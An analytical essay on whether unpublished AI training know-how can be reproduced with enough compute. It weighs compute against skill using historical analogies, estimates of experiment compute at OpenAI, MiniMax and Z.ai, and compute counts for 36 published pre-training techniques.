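# Whether unpublished AI training know-how can be reproduced with enough compute

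## Training know-how and the claim that compute can reproduce it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it by running huge quantities of text through it on thousands of specialised chips and adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, to correct its predictions. Companies and research groups publish technical reports on how they do this, but the reports contain only part of what another team would need to train a strong model. Training know-how consists of the choices, procedures and judgement that the reports leave out.

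People who work on AI disagree about what unpublished training know-how consists of. Some hold the compute claim, that it is mostly experimental results, which anyone with enough compute (computing power) can reproduce. Others hold the skill claim, that people's judgement and an organisation's way of working are a barrier that compute alone does not remove. The answer matters to companies that guard their methods and to compute governance, meaning rules that steer AI development by controlling chips, such as export controls, reporting thresholds and compute caps.

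### How developers build a model

Training has two stages. In pre-training, engineers run trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model, and software adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. The loss is the measure of the model's error. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, describes at length how it trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks where software can check the result and reward success.

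Theory gives little guidance at either stage. Hugging Face reports that training on scientific papers does not produce better models and can make small ones worse, even though the papers look like excellent training text. Their narrow academic style is too unlike the general text that models learn best from. Developers therefore test changes with ablations, small training runs that each change one thing from a baseline to see whether it helps. A change that helps at small size can fail at large size, so developers also do scaling runs, which are sets of runs at increasing size that check whether the result still holds. The final training run produces the model they release.

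Compute is measured in FLOPs or GPU-hours. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour. Development compute is all the compute a developer uses to build models. Experiment compute is the part not used for final training runs, and it covers ablations, scaling runs, data generation, failed models and unreleased models. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, experiment compute makes up most of development compute at AI companies.

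One example of the compute involved is Tülu 3, a post-training project at the research institute Ai2, which Nathan Lambert describes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*. The team started from Meta's published Llama 3.1 models and worked from mid-July to 21 November 2024. It ran about 80% of its experiments on the version with 8 billion parameters, normally on 8 or 32 GPUs for less than a day. About 19% used the 70-billion version, and only a handful used the one with 405 billion. The team also evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints (saved states of a model), including some intermediate versions and competitors' models. Using 100 to 600 GPUs for four to five months amounts to roughly 0.3 to 2.2 million GPU-hours.

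### What the reports leave out

Typical reports describe the experiments that worked. Hugging Face lists some of what they leave out, including debugging at two in the morning, sudden spikes in the loss, and a bug that quietly damaged training in the code that splits a model across processors. Its own team restarted a SmolLM3 run after a trillion tokens, and some of its promising ablations did not carry over to larger models. In Lambert's experience, post-training results now transfer very well from small models to big ones, so poor transfer may be mostly a pre-training problem.

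A table of final settings also omits the order in which a team made its decisions. Hugging Face's rule is to test every change, add each successful one to the baseline, and test the next change against that baseline, so each result depends on what the team had already adopted. Companies could publish their data mixtures (the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and so on) in a few lines. They often choose not to, even though Hugging Face ranks data curation as by far the most influential part of training after the speed at which a team can iterate.

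### Lasers and bombs

Some knowledge may be impossible to write down. The chemist Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". *Improving Tacit Knowledge Acquisition* (Simić, Olarte Martinez and colleagues, 2025) applies this phrase to language models. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, can be put into words or symbols, so people can copy it without meeting.

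In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how tacit knowledge spreads between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new high-pressure gas laser, in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, so money was hardly the obstacle. Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a laser, or had taken on somebody from it. Even the source laboratories did not know which details mattered. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very fine machining, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates,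 and an American one used aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked.

Some of the physicists Collins studied admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so his case is not purely about tacit knowledge. He also acknowledged that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything.

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to the dispute about compute. Eugene Wigner, who later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, advised a colleague against joining the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. He thought the only difficulty was making the plutonium, and that with enough of it the bomb would be easy. The claim about compute has the same form, with chips in place of plutonium. Wigner was wrong. The first plans for Los Alamos had room for 18 physicists and 20 assistants, but within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, partly because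 it had also taken on the purification of plutonium.

For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers. The designers did not fully trust their computer simulations. They relied on a feel for what would work, which they had developed by working with senior colleagues and comparing predictions with test explosions. One had tried to write it all down in a classified textbook and given up. Other states developed this judgement anew. According to the version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still needed four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Britain, with veterans of Los Alamos, needed five. But other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, and MacKenzie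 and Spinardi concede that these countries also had to produce their own nuclear material, so the time they took is weak evidence of how hard the design was.

The exception is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. It could draw on the national stock of nuclear material, and its cleared staff could read everything Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, in part because it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs. It had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. Of all the weapons cases, this is the most similar to an AI newcomer with plenty of chips and technical reports. It partly supports both sides, because the material and documents were not enough at first, but the delay was short.

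### The compute claim

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Most of what reports leave out is facts about what works, such as a data mixture, a training setting, or a design that holds up at large size.
2. A developer can find any such fact by experiment, without help from whoever found it first.
3. Compute is the scarce input to those experiments. Staff and software are comparatively easy to get.
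4. Therefore whoever has enough compute can reproduce the know-how.

Some people who train models support the third step. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could pre-train a model like Llama 3 today, and it advises newcomers to start from open software and proven published designs. Lambert thinks that two to four focused engineers could apply the Tülu methods. He says that all such projects are "bottlenecked by compute available" and calls compute the largest factor in success. But he also says that going beyond what others have documented takes ten times the resources of repeating it.

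The second step is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose a team faces ten yes-or-no choices, and the value of each depends on the others. Trying every combination takes 2^10 = 1,024 runs, about the number of checkpoints the Tülu team evaluated in its entire project. Twenty such choices would take over a million runs. No developer searches like this, and Hugging Face warns against exhaustive searches. It tells teams to test a change only when they have a reason to think it will help, and somebody has to supply that reason. Economists can measure how far more runs make up for worse guesses using the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input (here compute) can replace another (here researchers).

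### The skill claim

The opposing argument starts from that shortage of runs:

1. Possible experiments far outnumber those that any developer can afford, so progress depends on people who choose well among them and read the results correctly.
2. People acquire this judgement mainly by training models, preferably beside others who have done it before. Reading gives them little of it.
3. A model is one product made from many people's work, and some organisations combine that work much better than others for reasons that more chips do not change.
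4. Therefore compute alone does not reproduce the know-how.

Hugging Face calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and says that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Lambert gives the fullest account of how organisations affect training. He describes leaders who impose technical decisions that the experiments do not support, and teams that push their own work into the final model just to have contributed to it. Such groups can do good low-level research and still fail to combine it. He says Google took the longest of today's leading companies to get this right.

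The two claims are hard to separate because practice itself requires compute. A team can train a model every quarter only if it has enough chips. If skill is what a team has after enough training runs, then compute does produce it, though slowly, and the dispute is about how long that takes.

### Answers, skills and organisations

Know-how takes several forms, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one. An experiment can show which settings work. It can also teach the people who ran it skills, such as knowing what to try next or how to tell whether a spike in the loss comes from bad data or a bug. Over many experiments, a group may become a working organisation, with habits for deciding what goes into the model.

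Training know-how can be very valuable without being tacit. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at a Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, and asked for government help in protecting "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" from industrial espionage. He did not say whether the figure was what such a secret costs to find or what it is worth, and his request gave him a reason to choose a striking one. A few lines of code are easy to copy. An essay on the website Nintil calls this kind of knowledge private explicit knowledge, meaning that its holder could write it down but has an incentive not to. If most training know-how is of this kind, the compute claim is strong, since a rival can pay for the experiments and find the same lines. The rival can also skip the experiments if the lines become known.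 Know-how that reaches other developers through papers, open models, rumour or people changing jobs is called spillover.

Some of what looks like skill is a fact that nobody has discovered yet. Nintil recounts how Fogbank, a material in American nuclear weapons, took years and millions of dollars to make again, although the new team had the original instructions and could talk to people from the original project. The cause was an impurity that had been essential all along without anyone on the first team knowing it. Once discovered, this could be explained in a sentence. Similarly, one trial with a banister rail was enough to show that rough shapes would work for the laser electrodes.

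People take their skills with them when they change employers. A reply in *Are AGI labs building up important intangibles?*, an online discussion of companies that aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), points out that Anthropic set up its infrastructure for training large models in less than a year, but with the benefit of experience. Amodei had been vice president of research at OpenAI, and his cofounders came from a group there. An organisation's habits are harder to transfer. No single employee carries them, so hiring one good engineer from a rival does not bring them along, though a whole group that leaves together may well bring some.

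### Sufficient or necessary

The compute claim is that a newcomer with plenty of compute would succeed. Compute could be sufficient without being necessary, because a developer with few chips might get the know-how some other way. Epoch AI lists three ways to try: having better ideas, copying the leaders' innovations, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Success by copying or distillation would not refute the compute claim, but it would be a problem for a government that relied on chip limits to keep the know-how out of reach.

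Neither claim can be tested until it has bounds. If "enough compute" can mean any amount, defenders of the compute claim can attribute every failure to a lack of chips. A reasonable bound is as much development compute as the leaders used to reach a given level, available over a year or two. A developer that has matched the leaders' compute for that long and still produces weaker models is then evidence against the compute claim. So are gaps between developers that persist after adjusting for differences in compute.

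Defenders of the skill claim can also explain away any newcomer's success by crediting the veterans it hired. Their claim would be weakened if a team without such veterans reached the front soon after getting the chips, or if developers with equal compute were found to do about equally well. The same online reply cites EleutherAI, which it calls a group of talented amateurs, as a sign that experience is not crucial. EleutherAI's largest model had about 20 billion parameters when the biggest model had over 500 billion, so the group showed that it could run a sizeable training job, but not that it could match the leaders.

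Few cases can separate the two claims, because money buys both compute and skilled researchers. Epoch AI notes that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power, and it guesses that the companies with the most compute probably also have the best people. When such a company leads, its lead is consistent with both claims. The useful cases are developers with a lot of compute but a weak record, and developers with strong teams but few chips.

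## OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai: how much compute goes to experiments

If training know-how is mostly the results of experiments, its cost can be estimated from what companies spend on them. Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders have had to guess. But in January 2026, two Chinese developers of language models, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI article, compares those totals with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train. It sets the results beside Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

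| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Development compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final training runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final training runs in dollars | about $480 million | about $32 million | about $27 million |
| Other development compute per dollar of final runs | $9.40 | $3.40 | $7.10 |

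The last two rows are calculated from the rows above them. If we take the figures at face value, finding a recipe takes several times more compute than running it, and a legal threshold that counts only the final run misses most of the compute a developer uses.

### Turning FLOP into dollars

The share prospectuses contain totals for development compute but no price for any single model. Denain and Wu therefore took the FLOP count of each released model, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it with this formula:

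cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The peak is the maximum number of arithmetic operations a chip can do per second. Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10^14, the figure for Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak as the H100 but slower memory and links to other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that a training job reaches. They assume 15% to 35% for pre-training and for training on sample answers. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

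At 25% utilisation, each chip does 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600 = 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs 11.2 million GPU-hours and costs about $22 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The same run costs $12 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per GPU-hour, or $56 million at 15% and $3.00. Because the estimate varies this much with the assumptions, the decimal in "22.6%" is not very reliable.

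To estimate how this uncertainty affects the result, Denain and Wu drew the utilisation and the price at random 50,000 times and recalculated the shares each time. They applied each draw to every model because they regard utilisation and price as market conditions at the time. This is sensible, but as a result an error in either number pushes all the models' costs in the same direction and does not average out.

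Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, is the hardest to price. It consists largely of having the model produce attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training. The article gives utilisation for this work as 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Typical values in the appendix range are about a third of those in the main text, so using them would roughly triple the estimated cost.

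The assumed price per hour can also bias the shares, because the cost of the final runs depends on it, while the prospectus totals are what the companies paid. If MiniMax paid $3.00 an hour instead of about $2.10, the middle of the range, its final runs cost about 40% more than estimated and their share was about 32%. For final runs to make up half of development compute, their cost would have to be 2.2 times the estimate at MiniMax, 4.1 times at Z.ai and 5.2 times at OpenAI. The finding that they are a minority therefore looks safe for OpenAI and Z.ai and probable for MiniMax.

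### Which models to count

A company pays for compute some months before it releases the model. Denain and Wu therefore match each spending period to the models released one quarter later, so MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 goes with its 2025 releases. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, Denain and Wu count the base model's compute once. They leave out models that the companies trained for particular customers and never released publicly, and they think this omission makes little difference.

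The result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a version of MiniMax's video generator. Too little is public to estimate its training compute precisely, so Denain and Wu give a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for 2025, but it is over half of the $32 million in the table, so their figures are not quite consistent. They find the size reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue that year.

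Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is almost the same as Z.ai's share, but it is too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs from the numerator and leaves its experiments in the denominator. If Hailuo also took 32.7% of development compute, the share for MiniMax's other models would be about 18%.

Z.ai's total is also incomplete, because it covers only fees paid to outside compute providers. The company owns and leases some equipment, whose cost the prospectus does not report separately, so its true share for final runs is probably a little below 12.3%. MiniMax's total is simpler, since ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* notes that the company has no training clusters of its own.

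Epoch AI's separate comparison of company spending, also drawn from the prospectuses, puts MiniMax's development compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. The table gives $141 million for those nine months plus the quarter before them, so the two figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing. For Z.ai, the comparison gives $183 million in the first half of 2025, leaving only $33 million for the second half of 2024. If Z.ai's spending rose that steeply, moving the period by one quarter would change its share a good deal.

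### The OpenAI estimate

OpenAI's figures come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, which journalists then reported. Epoch AI warns that the figures are not completely reliable, partly because the last quarter of 2024 was still a projection. The documents list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference (running models for users) and $1 billion for research compute, a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which puts the research compute used in 2024 at $2 billion and the total with training compute at $5 billion. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs 8%.

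OpenAI labels $3 billion of its spending "training", six times what Epoch AI assigns to final runs. If all of that had gone on released models, final runs would have taken 60% of the money, and the conclusion would be the opposite. Nobody outside OpenAI knows where it draws the line between training and research, so the estimate depends on how well Epoch AI priced the final runs, especially GPT-4.5's, the most expensive of the period.

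Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5 from chips and training time rather than FLOP. It put the number of H100 chips at 40,000 to 100,000, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, and assumed they ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of these ranges give a cost of around $390 million, which would be most of the $480 million. If every value were at the top, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, or 24% of the $5 billion. For the other models, Epoch AI used wide ranges of FLOP, such as 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 for GPT-4o and 10^24 to 10^26 for the video model Sora Turbo. It is hard to reach $3 billion from any of these estimates.

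### Disclosures since March 2026

The largest new disclosure is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before a planned share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) examines the accounts. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers and at most $640 million to provide free access to its model Claude. The remainder, at least $5.93 billion or 66%, went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, compared with at least $1.20 billion a year earlier.

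In six months, Anthropic thus spent more on this group of activities than OpenAI spent on development compute in all of 2024. But the group combines three things, and Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" without disclosing how it decides the split, so nobody can calculate the share that went to final runs. The company's own use of Claude is also hard to classify, since staff may be using it to write research code, which counts as development compute, or for unrelated tasks such as answering email.

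In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, another Epoch AI analysis, Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending is nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and that OpenAI's is growing threefold a year.

The other large American developers have disclosed less. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but its head, Sam Altman, has said that it will not list this year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly seven times its total for 2024, so the 9.6% dates from when the company was much smaller. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, published a prospectus in May 2026. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), SpaceX says it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data centre while renting other capacity to Anthropic for $1.25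 billion a month. Its spending on data centres is therefore a poor guide to how much compute it uses for development.

According to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026), MiniMax and Zhipu are both preparing to list in mainland China as well. The listings could produce a second year of accounts for both companies. For now, the three estimates from March are the best available.

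### Do followers experiment less?

Denain and Wu used their estimates to test the prediction that followers use a larger share of their development compute on final runs than companies at the front do. A company at the front must run experiments to find out which of many plausible directions work. A follower should be able to skip many of these experiments, because it can get some of the answers through spillover or distillation, or from knowing that something is possible.

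MiniMax fits the prediction, with 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%. Anthropic has also accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which would have given it the right kind of help. Z.ai, at 12.3%, does not fit. Denain and Wu conclude that three data points with wide error bars are not strong evidence either way. I agree, because MiniMax's lead over Z.ai depends mostly on the cost of one video model, Hailuo. The comparison also uses 2024 data for OpenAI but periods that run well into 2025 for the other two, and training methods everywhere may have changed by then.

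The share may also be the wrong measure. If a follower needs a tenth of the leader's experiments and trains models a tenth as large, its share matches the leader's, even though it has saved 90% on experiments. Z.ai is close to this pattern, since OpenAI spent 23 times as much on development compute and 18 times as much on final runs. A fair test would compare what each company spent to reach the same level of performance, but these accounts do not make that possible.

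For the same reason, they do not show how much followers gain from spillover. In its essay on companies with less compute, Epoch AI infers from MiniMax's and Zhipu's spending that spillover is not enough to remove the cost of experiments. That inference is correct, but it does not show whether the two companies would have needed three times as many experiments without the leaders' published work, ten times as many, or hardly any more.

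### What the rest of the money bought

Much of the experiment compute may not have gone toward finding know-how, since it also covers synthetic data (text that one model generates for training another), basic research and unreleased models. No company has published the breakdown. If only a third of experiment compute went to ablations and scaling runs, OpenAI still spent about three times as much on them as on final runs, and Z.ai spent 2.4 times as much, but MiniMax spent only slightly more.

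The figures are also in dollars, and an idle chip costs as much to rent as a busy one. Chips often sit idle during research, between runs or after a crash, while engineers work hard to prevent this in a final run. If experiments reach half the utilisation of final runs, the final runs' share of FLOP is higher than their share of spending, at about 18% for OpenAI, 22% for Z.ai and 37% for MiniMax.

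Growth distorts the comparison in the same direction. Experiments come before the final run, so some of a year's experiments are for the next, more expensive model. If budgets triple every year and experiments run half a year ahead on average, the experiments in a given period are for models that cost about 1.7 times as much as those trained in that period. Comparing each model's experiments with its own final run would then lower OpenAI's $9.40 to about $5.40.

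None of these corrections makes the final run the larger part of the spending at any of the companies. They also don't show how much of the spending was necessary. Denain and Wu suggest that a competitor who learned what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. Based on their figures, a rival with OpenAI's complete recipe could save at most about nine-tenths of the bill, and one with MiniMax's about three-quarters. The saving would be smaller if the recipe required large amounts of synthetic data that the rival had to generate itself.

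A developer without the recipe might also spend less than the first one did, because companies run some experiments they don't need. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. Researchers will find uses for chips that are already paid for. But Anthropic says its customers want more compute than it has. It took in nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving them, so the compute it kept for research probably cost it a lot in lost sales. It would be unlikely to accept that if it thought the experiments were of little use.

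Even so, a company can be right to value experiments highly and still run many that a better team would have skipped, as defenders of the skill claim would expect. A company's accounts don't separate the failed runs that taught it something from those an experienced researcher would never have started.

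## Thirty-six published techniques: the compute needed to discover them

A company's accounts give the total for its experiments but not how many of them it needed. Another approach is to add up the compute behind each technique that worked. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) does this for 36 pre-training techniques and finds that researchers developed many of them with very little compute. That is hard to reconcile with companies spending most of their compute on experiments.

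### How Barnett counted

Barnett listed techniques used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, or the earlier models they build on. Both were among the best open models when they came out, and both have detailed technical reports. For each technique, he used the paper that introduced it to add up the FLOP for every model the researchers trained, including ablations. He also recorded hardware capacity, the combined peak speed of the researchers' chips, in TFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second). An H100 provides about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

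The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a simple case. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips and used 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total. The table gives this and other examples. Its last column converts FLOP to dollars as above, assuming 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour.

| Technique | What it does | FLOP | TFLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
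| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 | $20 |
| Transformer (2017) | Relates all the tokens in a text to each other at once | 4 × 10^19 | 85 | $90 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Saves memory when many chips train one model | Negligible | 50,000 | Negligible |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Does the Transformer's main calculation in chunks that suit a GPU's memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | $1,400 |
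| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Divides compute between a larger model and more text | 1.05 × 10^23 | Not reported | $240,000 |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at a time | 3.85 × 10^23 | Not reported | $870,000 |

Nine of the 36 techniques needed negligible FLOP to discover. Most of these, like ZeRO, do the same arithmetic as before but arrange it more efficiently. The result is mathematically identical, so researchers don't have to train a whole model to check its quality, and they can measure the speed in a few training steps. Those steps do require many chips. ZeRO took the equivalent of about 50 H100s, and a later method for splitting a model across chips took nearly 500.

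In the other 27 cases, the FLOP grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Computing performance per dollar improved by only about 1.3 times a year, so researchers were also spending more. The growth in FLOP doesn't show that newer techniques need more compute, because researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments. Barnett found that the FLOP in a paper rose with the hardware its researchers had.

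### Half the list under a cap

Barnett then asked how many of the techniques researchers could have developed with limited compute. A cap of about 10^21 FLOP, the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would have allowed about half. That much compute costs about $2,200 at the prices above. A hardware cap of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in training methods dramatically.

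Most of the techniques under the 10^21 FLOP cap date from before 2023. The cap covers 15 of the 22 techniques from that period but only three of the 14 since then. All three are ways to split training across chips, and two of them used far more than eight H100s. Only one of the 14 recent techniques, and 11 or 12 of all 36, would have met both the FLOP cap and the eight-H100 cap.

The hardware result is also incomplete, because only 23 of the 36 papers report their hardware. Of those, 14 used no more computing power than eight H100s could provide. The 13 papers that don't report their hardware include most of the compute-heavy ones. Eight H100s at 25% utilisation perform about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP a day, so they would take six days to match the compute used for GPT-2 and more than six years to repeat the multi-token prediction experiments.

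Researchers under a compute cap, though, would run smaller experiments, stop weak ones sooner and leave their chips running longer. Barnett's figures are therefore a minimum for the compute that researchers used, but they may have needed less. DeepSeek, for example, might have established its 2024 techniques with less compute if chips had been scarcer, though its papers don't show how much less. If the trends continue, Barnett expects the typical technique in 2028 to use about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and he thinks caps at that level may slow progress.

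### What the count leaves out

The count leaves out failed ideas and early attempts that the researchers never wrote up. It also covers only the paper that introduced each technique, although other teams often showed that it holds up in larger models. The $90 for the Transformer doesn't include the earlier research its inventors built on.

Barnett could not include the methods of closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose experiments may be much larger. If one of Dario Amodei's "$100 million secrets" cost that much to find, it cost thirty times as much as all 36 techniques together.

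Post-training is missing too. Barnett notes that it has generally used less compute than pre-training, though that may change as developers devote more compute to reinforcement learning. Post-training experiments also need a strong model to start from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that training on people's preferences, or training a model to reason, would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2. A researcher can test such an idea with little compute today only because somebody has already trained the base model.

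Data is another gap, since only four of the 36 techniques concern data or tokens. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tests how much data matters. Patel and Han took a representative training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that data quality may matter less in large models, which can absorb poor text without much harm. Their result fits Hugging Face's ranking of data curation above nearly everything else, so Barnett's list covers the less important part of pre-training know-how, at least at small scale. Finding a better filter also fits the compute claim well, because a team can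 try filters and compare the results without a theory of why one works.

### Techniques that need scale

Barnett measured how much compute it took to introduce a technique, but left open whether a small experiment can show the technique's value. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) separate techniques that help with any amount of compute from those whose main benefit appears only with a lot of it. They measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 2 means the technique reaches the baseline's result with half the compute, and a gain below 1 means it needs more compute than the baseline.

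They tested several techniques on two small GPT-2-style models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 training steps each. Rotary position embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text, had a gain of 1.87 in the smaller model and 1.35 in the larger. Sparse attention, which relates each token to only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.96 in the larger, so someone who tested it only at the smaller size would have rejected it.

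The evidence is thin, because sparse attention only matched the baseline, and two sizes are not enough to show a trend. The results are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the baseline, which by the paper's formula should give a gain of at least 1. The reported gain is below 1, so either the loss or the gain must be wrong.

The experiments of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, are more informative because they cover a range of sizes. The team at MIT compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, by training models with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. They fitted this formula to each design:

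loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on that text. A is a constant for each design, and α determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. They found α = 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's gain grows as C^0.28, because 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the gain. It was 7.9 at a fairly high loss and 29 at a lower one, and the team extrapolates to 77 at the compute levels of 2017.

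By contrast, a modern Transformer and one with early components had almost the same α. Changes such as better activation functions and normalisation each helped by roughly the same factor at every size tested, and for most of them that factor was less than 2.

The other technique they found to depend on scale is a rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule in 2020 that favoured larger models. The Chinchilla study replaced it in 2022 with one that increases both equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the two rules gave similar results over the range Kaplan had tested but diverged beyond it. By 2023 the newer rule gave a 3.7-fold gain.

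Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 compute levels. The move to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) had estimated from past results that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of about 22,000 from 2012 to 2023. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of that progress came from using the same few ideas with more compute.

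Their total depends heavily on extrapolation, because the experiments stop below 10^18 FLOP and the estimate is for 1.3 × 10^22. When the team changed the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might shrink the gap. The total could also be too low, because they treat mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the model works on each token, as a constant gain of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites estimates of 7 and 20 that keep growing with compute.

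A technique can depend on scale and still take little compute to discover. In 2017 the Transformer was already so far ahead of other models that $90 of compute was enough to show it. The Chinchilla rule needed experiments about 2,600 times as large, because small ones could not distinguish it from Kaplan's earlier rule. Later studies traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small models, but also to leaving some parameters out of the count and using a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. A more careful team could have corrected the last two problems without more chips.

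### Cheap discoveries and expensive experiments

The compute in Barnett's list totals about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost $3.3 million at the prices above. The half of the techniques that needed the least compute account for less than 0.2% of that total. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on compute in 2024 outside its final training runs, over a thousand times the $3.3 million.

Failed attempts can explain only a small part of the difference. If nine ideas failed for every one that worked, and each failure cost as much as a success, the total would be $33 million, which is under 1% of OpenAI's spending. Nobody has published the real failure rate. Compute replaces judgement more easily in finding out which ideas work than in any other part of know-how, because a team whose guesses are half as good needs about twice as many runs, which it can afford at $2,200 or less per idea.

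Checking techniques at large scale is a more plausible explanation. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites similar reports from other practitioners. Suppose a developer checks each of the 36 techniques once, and each check uses a tenth of the compute of the final training run. With one baseline run for comparison, the checks use 3.7 times as much compute as the final run. If each check uses a quarter, they use more than nine times as much. These ratios happen to be close to what MiniMax and OpenAI spent on other development compute per dollar of final runs. Real developers test several changes together and skip many checks, so the match is no evidence of how they work. But the example shows why the compute needed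 for checking can grow with the final model while the compute needed for discovery stays small.

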